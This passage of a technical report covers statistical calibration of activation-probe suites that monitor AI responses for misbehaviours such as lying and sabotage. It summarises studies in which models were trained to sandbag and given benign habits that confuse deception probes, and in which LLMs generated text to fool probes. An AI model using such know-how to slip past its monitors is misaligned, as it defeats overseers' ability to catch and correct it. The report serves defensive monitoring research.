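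Geneticists have found similar errors. Conneely and Boehnke (2007), in *So Many Correlated Tests, So Little Time!*, simulated tests of 20 markers in one gene, aiming for a 5% chance of any false positive. Cheverud and Nyholt's method gave 3.9%, which is too strict, and Li and Ji's gave 6.1%, which is too lax. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used larger sets of markers. A different eigenvalue formula gave 33,279 effective tests, but the false positives in their data implied 227,838. They noted that the effective number depends on the threshold and the type of analysis. But *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's method agreed closely with simulations.

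Conneely and Boehnke treat shuffling the real data as the gold standard. Shuffling removes any link to the disease but keeps the relationships among the markers, so they can count how often at least one test gives a false positive without estimating an effective number of tests. A probe suite doesn't need the shuffling, because ordinary traffic is almost all benign, and it is enough to count how often at least one probe fires on that traffic.

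### Which benign responses set probes off

Two studies have deliberately looked for harmless text that sets off probes, and they show what these unusual inputs can look like. Neither ran a suite of probes for different misbehaviours, so they can't show how often one text sets off several.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The red team could not train its models directly against probes, but it could give them harmless habits that might confuse a detector. It had seen deception probes fire by mistake on double negatives and on repeated multiple-choice options, so it trained one benign model and one sandbagging model to use both.

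The trick worked, and the habits caused many false activations. The blue team could see where these came from but found no clean way to correct for them. Another benign model also looked suspicious because its probe scores were higher than those on a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probes were still among the blue team's best tools, and correctly pointed to deception in the model that sandbagged most widely.

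The other study, *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), tested probes that detect high-stakes conversations and were built using McKenzie and colleagues' method. One language model wrote conversations meant to fool the probe, and another judged whether they were really high-stakes. The first model was then told which attempts had worked and tried again. When GPT-5 wrote the conversations, 20% of the first batch were false positives, rising to 88% in the second half of the run. With three other models, the overall rate was between 6% and 18%.

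These percentages measure how easily GPT-5 can find false positives, not how often they occur in normal use. The probes also used a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of the conversations might not pass a stricter one. But many of the successful texts could easily turn up in real traffic:

- A user asks whether it is safe to buy a $0.99 set of brushes for a drawing app, and quotes the licence's warnings about damages and arbitration.
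- An economics student asks for a fictional government briefing on a funding crisis, clearly labelled as a class exercise.
- A patient in an emergency room asks a chatbot about the wi-fi or the water fountain.
- A member of a miniature wargaming club has secretly modified a model to gain an advantage, and worries about an inspection.

The first three combine alarming vocabulary or a serious setting with a trivial request. The last is less clear, and Blandfort and Graham acknowledge that the judge may have been wrong to call such conversations low-stakes, since they could matter a lot to the user. The judge also made the opposite error, such as rating trouble updating a mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes.

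Fiction and role play are another common cause of false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes flagged both, perhaps because the probes had learned to tell factual writing from creative writing. If several probes in a suite have learned this distinction, a request for a short story could trigger all of them.

### Measuring the any-alarm rate directly

An operator can estimate the any-alarm rate without estimating correlations by running the whole suite on a sample of benign traffic at the chosen thresholds. The estimate is the fraction of responses that set off at least one probe, which already accounts for any overlap between the probes. At the example's base rate, 100,000 random responses contain about one real case, so at these thresholds the operator can treat the sample as entirely benign. The sample has to resemble the traffic the suite will face,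 or it may mislead the operator as the small set of chats misled the blue team.

The operator should also record which probes fired on each flagged response, and count the alarms that each probe raised alone. Switching off a probe removes only those alarms, because some other probe would still flag the rest. Suppose the suite flags 10,500 of 100,000 benign responses, and three of its probes have these invented results:

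| Probe | False alarms | False alarms it alone raised |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1,000 | 150 |
| Exploit writing | 1,000 | 120 |
| Lying | 1,000 | 900 |

All three probes have the same false-positive rate, but switching off the lying probe would remove 900 alarms, while switching off the malware probe would remove only 150. Similarly, a stricter threshold on one probe lowers the any-alarm rate only when it removes alarms on responses that no other probe flagged. An operator who needs to cut false alarms should therefore look first at the probes that raise the most false alarms on their own, and check how much real misbehaviour those probes catch that the others miss.

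This list can understate how many alarms near-duplicate probes cause. If the malware and exploit probes fire together, with no other probe, on another 700 responses, those 700 aren't counted for either probe. Switching off both would remove 150 + 120 + 700 = 970 alarms, so the count is worth repeating for pairs or groups of probes that often fire together.

A probe that reads every token has more chances to raise a false alarm, just as a larger set of probes does. If a probe fired independently on 0.01% of benign tokens, it would fire at least once in 3.9% of 400-token responses, and 20 such probes would flag 55% of them. Scores on neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the real increase should be smaller. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* gives a parallel from the school trial, in which researchers checked the growing data 100 times for an effect that didn't exist. At a 5% false-positive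 rate per check, 100 independent checks would give at least one false positive 99% of the time, but these overlapping checks did so only 38% of the time.

Operators can calibrate each probe on its highest score in each response, so they don't have to model how many tokens the response has or how closely the token scores are related. If the highest score is above the threshold, the probe fires at least once. Gao does the same for agents that make repeated attempts at a task, using the highest score across the harmless attempts. Joint calibration extends this to the whole suite by setting a single threshold for the most extreme score from any probe.

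## Choosing which error rate to control

An operator who can measure a suite's false alarms still has to choose which error rate to control. Statisticians use several, and the same thresholds can look strict by one and far too loose by another.

### Four error rates for the same suite

Let K be the number of probes in the suite, and V the number that fire on a response even though their target is absent. Let F be the number of false alarms in a day, and A the total number of alarms that day. The table shows four error rates for the running example, assuming the probes are independent. In the last column, each probe gets a twentieth of the 0.1% budget.

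| Error rate | Formula | Each probe at 1% | Each probe at 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per probe | average of V / K | 1% | 0.005% |
| Family-wise error rate per response | probability that V ≥ 1 | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Expected false alarms per day | benign responses × family-wise error rate | 182,000 | 1,000 |
| False discovery rate over a day's alarms | average of F / A, or 0 if there are no alarms | 99.996% | 99.8% |

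The false-positive rate per probe suits a developer comparing probes, or a team that reads the alarms of only one. The family-wise error rate suits a service that blocks a response whenever any probe fires, because the user doesn't care which probe fired. For a benign response, this rate is the same as the any-alarm rate. The expected number of false alarms suits an operator deciding how many reviewers to hire. Once traffic is known, limiting this number is the same as limiting the family-wise error rate.

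The false discovery rate matters to reviewers who need to take alarms seriously. Unlike the other three error rates, it depends on how much misbehaviour there is, so an operator can't calculate it from benign traffic alone, and it could change suddenly even if the thresholds stay the same.

With the stricter thresholds in the last column, each probe catches 19% of its targets instead of 75%, so the suite finds about 2 of the 10 real cases a day instead of 8.

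### Benjamini–Hochberg across the probes of one response

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) describes the best-known less strict correction, which works on p-values. The p-value of a probe score is the estimated probability that a benign response scores at least as high on that probe. To keep the false discovery rate below a target q across K tests, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with q/K, the next with 2q/K, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as detections.

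The limits get looser along the list, so several strong results make it easier to accept a weaker one. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with 15 comparisons between two heart-attack treatments. At a 5% level, the Bonferroni correction accepts only the three differences with p-values of at most 0.33%. Their procedure also accepts a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.95%, because the limit for the fourth p-value is 4 × 5% / 15, or 1.33%.

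Some AI systems already use the procedure within a single item. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks AI agents' messages about running an energy system, applies it to all the claims made in one step and flags a message if any of its claims fails. *SConU* (2025) applies it to several uncertainty scores for one question and declines to answer if any score fails.

Controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate gains almost nothing for a probe suite, because the two rates are equal on benign responses. Every probe that fires on a benign response is wrong, so the share of false results among the probes that fire is 100% if any probe fires, and counts as 0% if none does. The false discovery rate is the average of that share, which equals the probability that at least one probe fires. That probability is the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that the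 two rates are equal for any set of tests in which no effect is real.

In the example, 99.999% of responses are benign. Even if the other 0.001% contributed nothing to the average, keeping the false discovery rate within a response below 0.1% would require an any-alarm rate below 0.1% / 0.99999, which is effectively 0.1%.

Benjamini–Hochberg raises a few more alarms than Bonferroni. With 20 probes and q = 0.1%, both raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.005%, but Benjamini–Hochberg also raises one if two p-values are below 0.01%, or three are below 0.015%. If the probes are independent, these extra conditions add about one false alarm every two days and catch about one more real case every six years.

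The usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, so it may not cover correlated probes. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) argues that scores computed from the same input do not meet this condition. It applies the procedure to several scores of one input to an image classifier, and divides every p-value limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of scores, to keep the guarantee valid under any dependence. For 20 probes that sum is 3.6, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0014%. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence, and its limit is less strict, at 0.005%. In the example, the corrected procedure would cut the detection rate from 19% to 12%.

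Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful when one misbehaviour raises many scores at once. If ten of the 20 probes each had a p-value of 0.04%, Bonferroni would miss the response, but the ordinary version of Benjamini–Hochberg would flag it, because its limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.05%. This may have helped Magesh and colleagues, who used 11 scores and a false-alarm rate of 10%. They detected 97% to 98% of images from four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 92% to 96% for the best of three existing methods. But each of those methods used one kind of score, so the gain may come from combining several kinds. Probe suites also call for caution because the looser limits would make it easier to flag odd but harmless texts that set off many probes together.

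### Benjamini–Hochberg over a day's responses

The false discovery rate over all of a day's alarms is a different quantity. When there are many alarms, it is close to one minus precision, so it depends on the base rate. An operator would control it by running Benjamini–Hochberg across responses instead of across probes.

Each response then needs a single p-value for the whole suite. A simple choice is the smallest of its 20 probe p-values multiplied by 20. After the day's million responses are in, the operator sorts these combined p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at position i with i × q / 1,000,000.

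Suppose the operator wants half of the alarms to be true and sets q to 50%. The first limit is then 0.00005%, which a response meets only if some probe scores above 5.45. With independent responses and exact p-values, the procedure would raise about two false alarms a day in the example and catch a real case about once a week. More than 90% of its alarms would be false in the long run. It would still meet its target, because the target applies to the average of each day's share of false alarms. Nearly half of all days would have no alarms, and those days count as 0%.

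Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, distinguish this average from the marginal false discovery rate, which divides the expected number of false discoveries by the expected number of all discoveries. An operator who cares about long-run precision needs the marginal version. No procedure can guarantee a low ratio when misbehaviour may be absent, because every alarm would then be false. Robertson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting zero discoveries as one in the denominator.

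The procedure raises its limit when misbehaviour becomes common. If an attack produced 10,000 misbehaving responses in a day, the limit would rise to about 0.25%, giving roughly 2,500 true alarms and 2,500 false ones. These roughly 5,000 alarms would meet the precision target but would be five times what the reviewers can read. A fixed any-alarm rate of 0.1% would give about 1,900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. That is also too many to read, but the number of false alarms would not grow with the attack.

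The p-values also have to be accurate when they are very small. An operator estimates them by comparing each score with those of a calibration set, a collection of known benign responses. N calibration examples can't give a p-value below 1/(N + 1), as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, which uses the same kind of test to show that a model has memorised a text. With 100,000 calibration responses, the smallest p-value is about 0.001% for one probe, or about 0.02% for the whole suite after multiplying by 20. The operator could then raise an alarm only on days when at least 400 responses each scored higher than the entire calibration set on some probe.

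All the responses share that calibration set, so their p-values are not independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate, but only on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has just one set, and if it contains unusually few high scores, the false discovery rate will be too high every day. The paper also offers more cautious p-values that are valid for most individual calibration sets, though using them sometimes reduces detection.

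The false discovery rate suits research on models better. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to claims about patterns in a model's behaviour, such as how often its summaries exceed 100 words. Existing methods based on language models made false claims 40% to 95% of the time. A variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any dependence between tests reduced this to around the 10% target, but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. Researchers can accept that trade-off because many of the patterns they test are real, whereas almost none of the responses that a probe suite scores contain misbehaviour.

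### Controlling the rate over a stream

A service that blocks responses can't wait until the end of the day. Online methods decide on each response as it arrives, using only the decisions made so far. Robertson and colleagues describe LORD++, the closest online equivalent of Benjamini–Hochberg. It starts with a small allowance for errors, spends part of it on every test, and earns more each time it raises an alarm. The limit for the p-value of response t is

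αₜ = w₀γₜ + (α − w₀)γₜ₋ₐ + α(γₜ₋ᵦ + γₜ₋꜀ + …)

Here α is the target, w₀ is the initial allowance, and a, b, c and so on are the positions of earlier alarms (ᵦ stands for b). The γ values decrease, add up to 1, and set how quickly the method uses up each reward.

With the default series and a target of 50%, a single reward sets the limit for the next response at about 2.7%. After 100,000 responses, which is the average gap between real cases in the example, the same reward contributes only 0.000015%. At that limit, the suite would catch about 1 in 250 of its targets. A harmless response would therefore be much more likely to set off an alarm if it arrived just after another alarm.

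Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) call the shrinking of the limits "alpha-death" in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*. They simulated anomalies with scores 3 standard deviations above normal, the same shift as in the running example. As anomalies became rarer, the detection rates of LORD and two more elaborate methods, SAFFRON and ADDIS, all fell towards zero. They keep the limit above a fixed minimum by giving old decisions less and less weight, which changes the guarantee to one about recent alarms. Rare anomalies are still hard to tell from extreme normal scores, a problem they describe for both online and batch methods.

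These methods also need p-values that remain valid whatever alarms came before. To control the ordinary false discovery rate, Robertson and colleagues require the p-values of benign responses to be independent of all the others. Successive responses in a conversation share most of their context, so their p-values are unlikely to be independent. Small errors in the p-values have a limited effect. If benign responses get small p-values 20% too often, the guaranteed limit rises by 20%, from 50% to 60%. But errors in the extreme tail could easily be much larger.

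When misbehaviour is rare and the number of reviewers is fixed, an operator should therefore control the any-alarm rate, and measure precision without trying to guarantee it.

### The case against correcting at all

Some researchers object to any correction for the number of tests. The epidemiologist Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, pointed out that a test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate whether a researcher runs one test or a billion. Corrections reduce false positives only by making tests miss more real effects. Rothman also thought corrections rested on an implausible "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for everything researchers observe.

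The point about missed effects applies fully to probes, as the fall in detection from 75% to 19% shows. The objection to the universal null hypothesis does not apply, because 999,990 of the example's million daily responses contain nothing for any probe to find, whereas in science it may be strange to assume that none of the effects under study is real.

Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on what happens after a probe fires. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) recommends controlling the overall error rate when a family of tests leads to one conclusion, and allows separate corrections for separate families. Rubin, in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, argues that a researcher needs no correction for a claim about one hypothesis, even if the same study tests many others. A joint conclusion needs a correction when any one positive result is enough to support it.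 A service that blocks a response when any probe fires is drawing this kind of conclusion, so all its blocking probes form one family.

If one team reviews alarms about malware and another reviews alarms about lying, each may be able to set its own limit without considering how many probes the other runs. Both teams then spend time on any response that triggers alarms for both. But splitting up the reviewers doesn't increase the total number of alarms they can read. If the example's 1,000 daily reviews were divided equally among 20 teams, one for each probe, each team could read 50 alarms a day, or 0.005% of responses, which is the same limit per probe as the Bonferroni correction gives.

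### Which probes to name as the reason

A reviewer or a blocked user may want to know why a response was flagged. Naming the probes responsible requires a stronger guarantee than raising the alarm does. Weak control limits the chance of a false positive only when no target is present, while strong control limits the chance of wrongly naming any probe, regardless of which other targets are present.

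Weak control is enough for deciding whether to flag a response, because an alarm is false only if the response is benign. It is not enough for reporting which probes fired correctly. In the example where each probe has a 1% false alarm rate, a response that contains malware has a 17% chance of setting off at least one of the 19 other probes.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a method with strong control. Sort the p-values and compare the smallest with the error rate divided by the number of tests. If it passes, divide by one fewer for the next, and continue until a p-value fails. Suppose a suite of five probes has an error rate of 0.1%, and one flagged response has these p-values:

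| Probe | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Exploit writing | 0.022% | 0.02% | 0.025% | 0.04% |
| Lying | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.033% | 0.06% |
| Sabotage | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Sycophancy | 30% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The malware probe passes Holm's first limit, 0.1% / 5, and the exploit probe passes the next, 0.1% / 4. The lying probe fails at 0.1% / 3, so the procedure stops there. The operator can therefore name malware and exploit writing. With Bonferroni, the operator could name only malware, and with Benjamini–Hochberg, everything except sycophancy.

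To see why Holm's method works, suppose m of the five targets are absent. Before the method first names a probe for an absent target, it can have named at most the 5 − m probes for targets that are present. At least m probes therefore remain, so the limit at that step is at most 0.1% / m. Each of the m probes for absent targets has at most a 0.1% / m chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.1%, however the probes are related.

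Hommel (1988) showed that Benjamini–Hochberg does not guarantee that the chance of wrongly naming any target stays within the chosen level when other targets are present. Suppose that level is 0.1% in a suite of 20 probes, and ten targets are present and their probes all fire strongly. Each of the other ten probes then has a p-value limit of at least 0.055%, so the chance of wrongly naming at least one target is about 0.55%.

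Holm's method flags the same responses as Bonferroni, because both start with the same limit for the smallest p-value. On a flagged response, it can name more probes than Bonferroni but never fewer, so Aickin and Gensler (1996) call it uniformly better in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*. They also show how to compute adjusted p-values from it, which an operator could show next to each alarm. In the table, the exploit probe's adjusted value is 4 × 0.022%, or 0.088%, which is below the error rate of 0.1%.

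Strong control is harder to achieve with probes than the formula makes it look. The p-values are computed from benign responses, but the lying probe may also score higher on malware than on ordinary text, even when nobody is lying. Its p-value would then be too small on responses that contain malware, where the alarm needs to name the right misbehaviour. The operator can check for this by running each probe on responses that contain the other misbehaviours. Even with strong control, the misbehaviour an alarm names is usually absent, because 99.8% of alarms at the example's budget come from benign responses.

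### False alarms per user

A low error rate per response can still mean a high error rate per user. At an any-alarm rate of 0.1% per response, a user with n benign responses has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm, if alarms are independent across responses.

| Benign responses from one user | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
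| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If a false alarm blocks only one response, the expected number of false alarms is the better guide, and one per 1,000 responses may be tolerable. If a single alarm can suspend an account, the family of tests covers the user's whole history. To keep the chance of a wrongful suspension below 5% over 1,000 responses, the any-alarm rate would have to be about 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. Alternatively, the operator could suspend an account only after three alarms, which would wrongly suspend 8% of harmless users over 1,000 responses.

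In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a user's work tends to stay on the same subjects. Suppose 1% of users have a false-alarm rate of 10% and everyone else has none. The average is still 0.1%, but only 1% of users get false alarms, and those with 1,000 responses get about 100 each. The three-alarm rule would suspend nearly all of them.

Gao found a small example of such clustering. A monitor that read the visible text rather than activations raised false alarms on 2 of 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both involved the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%. Two alarms are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why an operator should check the rate for each group of users and each kind of task as well as the average.

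The same choice of unit arises when a monitor checks a response step by step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets its false-alarm limit for the whole output, so a correct solution to a maths problem counts as one false alarm however many of its steps look suspicious. Most of the paper's monitors stayed within the limit, including simple ones with a fixed threshold, but a more complex one exceeded it on one model at limits of 5% and 10%.

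## Setting the thresholds: one for all probes or one for each

An operator who has chosen an any-alarm rate of 0.1% still has to set a threshold for each of the 20 probes. Many sets of thresholds give that rate, but some catch far more misbehaviour than others.

### One raw cut-off for all probes

The simplest method is to compare every score with the same number. This works in the running example because all 20 probes' scores on benign responses follow the same bell-shaped curve. A cut-off of 3.89 gives each probe a false-positive rate of 0.005%, and if the probes are independent, the any-alarm rate is 0.1%.

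Real probes rarely share a scale. The scale of a linear probe's score depends on the size of its weights, which depends on training details such as how strongly the developer penalised large weights. Suppose one of the 20 probes has weights twice as large. It ranks responses as before, but its benign scores now have a standard deviation of 2, and its targets average 6 instead of 3. To keep the any-alarm rate at 0.1%, the operator must raise the shared cut-off to 6.18. The rescaled probe then produces almost every false alarm and catches 46% of its targets, while each of the other 19 catches fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the 10 real cases a day are spread evenly over the 20 misbehaviours, the suite catches about one every four days, when it could have caught nearly two a day.

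This failure is easy to overlook because the any-alarm rate is what the operator planned. It shows up only in the detection rates or in a count of each probe's false alarms.

The operator could put the probes on a common scale by subtracting each probe's average benign score and dividing by its standard deviation, but the upper tails could still have different shapes. Suppose one probe's benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but have the shape of a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a fatter tail than a normal distribution. Its scores would exceed 3.89 on 0.2% of benign responses, which is 40 times the probe's share of the budget and twice the budget of the whole suite.

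Scores that all run from 0 to 1 can have the same problem. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) studied a pipeline of three models that find names in a text, match them to entries in a knowledge base, and sort them into types. Each stage gives an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. As a check, Kotte set the first stage's threshold using the second stage's scores. About 90% of the first stage's scores should have fallen below the threshold, but only 57% did.

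### An equal false-positive rate for each probe

The Bonferroni correction avoids these problems by giving each probe an equal share of the budget, 0.1% / 20 = 0.005%. The operator sets each probe's threshold at the score that only 0.005% of benign responses exceed. Because each threshold comes from the probe's own benign scores, the probes can have different units and tail shapes.

As shown earlier, Bonferroni keeps the suite within its false-alarm budget however the probes are related. Some papers, including *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023), incorrectly describe it as assuming independence.

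The Šidák correction does need one. It takes the formula for the any-alarm rate of independent probes and solves it for the rate of each probe:

false-positive rate per probe = 1 − (1 − budget)^(1/K)

For 20 probes and a budget of 0.1%, the Šidák correction gives each probe a false alarm rate of 0.0050024%, which allows about one more false alarm every two days than Bonferroni. If the probes tend to avoid firing together, the overall rate under Šidák can exceed the budget, though here only by a similarly tiny amount. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a monitoring system that supports the Šidák correction for two detectors running side by side, but acknowledges not having shown that the correction is valid for them. Because Šidák allows so few extra false alarms, an operator may as well use Bonferroni.

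The main weakness of both methods is that they set thresholds stricter than they need to be when false alarms overlap. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that Bonferroni ignores positive correlation between tests and so misses more real effects than necessary. In the running example, a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of probes would lower the any-alarm rate to 0.031%. Reviewers would then get about 310 false alarms a day, although they have time for 1,000.

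### Joint calibration

Joint calibration recovers the unused budget by measuring the overlap. It sets one cut-off for the whole suite, but applies it to p-values, which are on the same scale for every probe. The steps are:

1. Run all the probes on a calibration set of benign responses.
2. Turn each score into a p-value, using the same probe's scores on the calibration set.
3. For each benign response, keep only the smallest of its 20 p-values.
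4. Sort these smallest p-values and choose the cut-off that 0.1% of them fall below.
5. For each probe, find the score that corresponds to this cut-off and use it as the probe's threshold.

Once the operator has the thresholds, the suite works as it would under Bonferroni, comparing each probe's score to that probe's own threshold. The probes still have equal false-positive rates, but these rates are as high as the budget allows.

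Suppose a calibration set has 100,000 benign responses, and a suite of 20 probes may flag 100 of them. Under Bonferroni, each probe flags its five highest-scoring responses. If the probes' lists don't overlap, they cover 100 responses, which is the limit. With a correlation of 0.9, the lists overlap so much that they cover only about 31. Joint calibration accounts for this overlap by lengthening every list equally until together they cover 100 different responses, which happens when each list has about 18.

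The table shows the effect in the running example, where Bonferroni always gives a detection rate of 18.7%.

| Correlation between probes | Any-alarm rate under Bonferroni | False-positive rate of each probe under joint calibration | Detection rate under joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.005% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.088% | 0.006% | 19.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.031% | 0.018% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 46.4% |

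If probe scores follow bell-shaped curves, joint calibration helps much only when the correlation is very high. It can help far more if a few odd texts set off the whole suite. Suppose 1 in 2,000 benign responses is so odd that all 20 probes score 6 on it, and the probes' scores are independent on all other responses. The odd responses alone would give each probe a false-positive rate of 0.05%, ten times its share under Bonferroni. To stay within that share, the operator would have to raise every threshold above 6, where a probe catches only about 0.1% of its targets. Joint calibration counts each odd response as one false alarm, so these responses use only half the false-alarm budget. The other half allows thresholds of about 4.06, where each probe catches 15% of its targets.

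The method comes from Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 book on resampling. It uses the same kind of shuffling that geneticists use for correlated markers, records the most extreme result from each shuffle, and compares the real results with those extremes. The max-T version uses the largest test statistic, and the min-P version uses the smallest p-value. Timans and colleagues adapted the idea to calibration sets, which make the shuffling unnecessary. They use ranks, which are equivalent to p-values for this purpose. They also point out that the largest raw score is a fair summary only if the tests share a scale.

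*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that no other method with one fixed cut-off detects more real effects than the Westfall–Young procedure at the same family-wise error rate. The proof assumes a very large number of tests, few real effects, and dependence only between tests in the same block. Twenty probes that read the same activations may not meet these conditions, so the theorem suggests but doesn't prove that the procedure is optimal for them.

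### Comparisons from other monitoring tasks

The best available comparisons of Bonferroni and joint calibration come from outside probe suites, on problems that also require keeping one overall error rate across several scores.

Timans and colleagues predicted several quantities at once and put an interval around each prediction, aiming for all the true values to fall inside their intervals 90% of the time. In a test with 16 product prices, they all did so 96% of the time with Bonferroni, an error rate of 4% when 10% was allowed. With the rank method, they all did so 90% of the time, and the intervals were 29% narrower than Bonferroni's. Narrower intervals correspond to looser thresholds for probes.

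Another of their tests shows that mixing scales can widen the intervals. For three measures of website traffic, the rank method gave intervals with an average width of 32, compared with 47 for Bonferroni and 54 for the raw method, which uses the largest raw error. Calibrating jointly on raw scores was therefore worse than using Bonferroni, which doesn't calibrate jointly. On the other two datasets, the raw method beat Bonferroni and came closer to the rank method.

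In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) monitored an image generator to catch it reproducing pictures from its training data. The generator turns noise into a picture in 18 steps, and a small network estimates the risk after each step. They allowed false alarms on 5% of the harmless pictures and tested two kinds of input to the network. With Bonferroni, the monitor raised false alarms on 2.1% and 1.7% of those pictures, compared with 4.4% and 5.0% with joint calibration. Jing and colleagues explain that scores at neighbouring steps are closely related, so a picture that crosses the threshold at one step often crosses it at others.

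Using more of the budget barely improved detection, because both methods already caught more than 99% of the copied pictures. Joint calibration did raise the alarm earlier, noticeably with one of the two inputs. The task was also unusually easy, because it excluded about two-thirds of the pictures as neither clearly copied nor clearly new. The 18 scores all estimate the same probability, so calibrating on the largest raw score was safe. Scores from probes for malware and lying are unlikely to be as comparable or as closely related.

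Kotte's pipeline gave the opposite result. Kotte calibrated on the largest raw score of the three stages and allowed at least one score to exceed its limit in up to 10% of texts. Joint calibration kept all three scores within their limits in 96.4% of texts, compared with 93.4% for Bonferroni and 86.5% with no correction. Kotte counts this as a success for joint calibration, but an operator who wants to use the full 10% would see it as a drawback, because joint calibration used only 3.6% and Bonferroni used 6.6%.

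Under Kotte's theorem, joint calibration with an allowance of 10% should have kept about 90% of texts within the limit. It kept 96.4%, the same share as with an allowance of 5%, which suggests that many texts had tied scores, so the cut-off could not be set precisely. With an allowance of 20%, it kept only 76.6% rather than 80%, probably because the test texts were harder than the calibration texts. When Kotte pooled and reshuffled the two sets, the first stage alone met its 90% target, but on the original test texts it reached only 86%. Joint calibration therefore needs scores with few ties and a calibration set that resembles the traffic.

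### The price in detection

Any method that keeps a larger suite within the same false-positive budget needs stricter thresholds, unless the probes all fire on exactly the same benign responses. In the running example, a probe has a detection rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 1%. That falls to 46% if the probe uses the whole 0.1% budget alone, and to 19% if 20 independent probes split that budget equally.

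The loss depends on the quality of the probes. The table shows detection rates for probes whose targets score 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations above benign responses.

| Probes sharing the 0.1% budget | False-positive rate of each | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 6% | 29% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 3% | 19% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% | 40% |

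In a suite of 20, a probe with a shift of 4 catches nearly three times as many of its targets as a probe with a shift of 3, although their AUROCs are almost the same (0.998 and 0.983). Developers should therefore compare probes at the false-positive rate they will have in the suite.

They can also try to train monitors to work better at low false-positive rates. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, optimizing it only for performance at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version tuned for a 5% limit did much worse than the original, catching 57% instead of 72%. Gao describes the experiment as exploratory because he had already seen the test results.

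A larger suite can still catch more overall. If the example's 10 real cases a day are spread evenly over the 20 misbehaviours, a single probe with the whole budget catches one case about every four days, because it covers only a twentieth of the cases. The full suite catches nearly two a day. But if one kind of misbehaviour makes up more than about 40% of cases, an operator would catch more by running only the probe for that kind.

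Adding a weak probe is harder to justify. Suppose an operator has a probe with a shift of 3 and adds one with a shift of only 1 (an AUROC of 0.76). If they share the 0.1% budget equally, the first probe's detection rate falls from 46% to 39%, and the second catches only 1% of its targets. Adding the weak probe is worthwhile only if its target is at least about seven times as important as the first probe's, considering both how common it is and how much harm it does.

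*AgentDecept* (October 2026) reported a steeper fall in detection than in this example. Its probe for false statements caught 57% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 19% at 1%. If the probe's scores followed bell-shaped curves, its AUROC of 0.979 would mean a fall from about 79% to 71%. The comparison is rough, since there were only 37 deceptive runs and the paper counts false positives per turn but detections per run. But it suggests that a probe can lose most of its detections when its share of the budget is halved.

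The combined detector described earlier, which added probes for concealment and evasive wording, lost about a third of the detections at the 2% setting. It lost almost none at 1%, where it caught 18%. The developers had so few real examples of concealment and evasion that they had to add invented dialogues to the training data.

### Sharing the budget unequally

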